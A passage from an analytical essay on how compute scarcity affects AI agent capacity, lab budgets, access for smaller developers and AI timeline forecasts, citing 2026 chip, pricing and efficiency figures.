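The number of agents the world can run could therefore keep growing quickly for a while even if computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grows more slowly. The gap between the two growth rates should narrow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the stock. Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the Rubin generation, should increase agent capacity per chip about 2.2-fold rather than eightfold.

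Lower precision accounts for part of the gain. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit numbers, did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100 using 8-bit numbers. That difference reflects both the newer chip and the shorter number format, and developers can't keep shortening the format.

Designers can also build different chips for different parts of the work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) observes that some agent tasks need far more memory per unit of arithmetic than others, and names Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early chip made specifically for inference. Reading prompts mostly takes arithmetic, so using separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers could save scarce HBM.

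Labs have to divide their compute between customers and research. A lab with 100 units of compute might use 27 for customers, the share in Anthropic's accounts, and 73 for research and training. If customers then need twice as much and the total doesn't grow, research and training fall to 46 units, a cut of 37%. If the total grows 1.35-fold while customer demand doubles, they can still rise to 81. A lab that needs revenue to pay for its chips will find it hard to turn customers away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate bottlenecks, because a shortage of any one can slow progress.

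### Who gains and who loses

Companies that own chips or rent them on long contracts benefit when compute is scarce. A lab that signed a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 pays about 28% less per hour than one that waited until March 2026.

The users who can earn the most from the best models will keep them. Epoch AI expects programmers to go on paying for the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Everyday users may lose less from this than it sounds. In May 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about as well as OpenAI's best model of August 2025. Its output cost $4 per million tokens, while output from the newer GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much.

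Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI estimate that a fixed level of AI ability becomes 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, it would take a little over three months for falling prices to offset a doubling in the price of compute. The estimate is based on a single test of multiple-choice science questions, and some of the price drop came from hardware growth, which would be slowing in this scenario.

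Smaller developers and university researchers are in a worse position because they often rent compute at short notice and can't outbid a large lab. They also gain less from each new algorithm if the benefits grow with scale. But they can copy the leaders' methods. With efficiency rising tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about a year. A slowdown at the frontier would then shrink the lead, as long as the methods still spread.

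### How AI timelines treat a slowdown

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability assume that efficiency will rise smoothly whatever happens to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* criticises this assumption and cites the scenario *AI 2027* as an example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more careful. It calculates that the largest training runs could use about 3,000 times more compute by 2030, but only if fivefold annual growth continues.

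*From AGI to ASI* multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. If algorithms contribute a factor of 3 and better chips 1.3, higher spending must contribute about 2.6. With flat spending, effective compute would grow only 3.9-fold a year, which is about 41% slower on a logarithmic scale, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

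The shortest timelines would change least. In *AI 2027* and similar scenarios, AI takes over much of AI research before the end of the decade, so a slowdown that began in 2029 would come too late to prevent it. Later dates would move a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a milestone arrives by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2035. If progress runs at half speed from 2029, the 50% date stays at 2029 and the 90% date moves to 2041.
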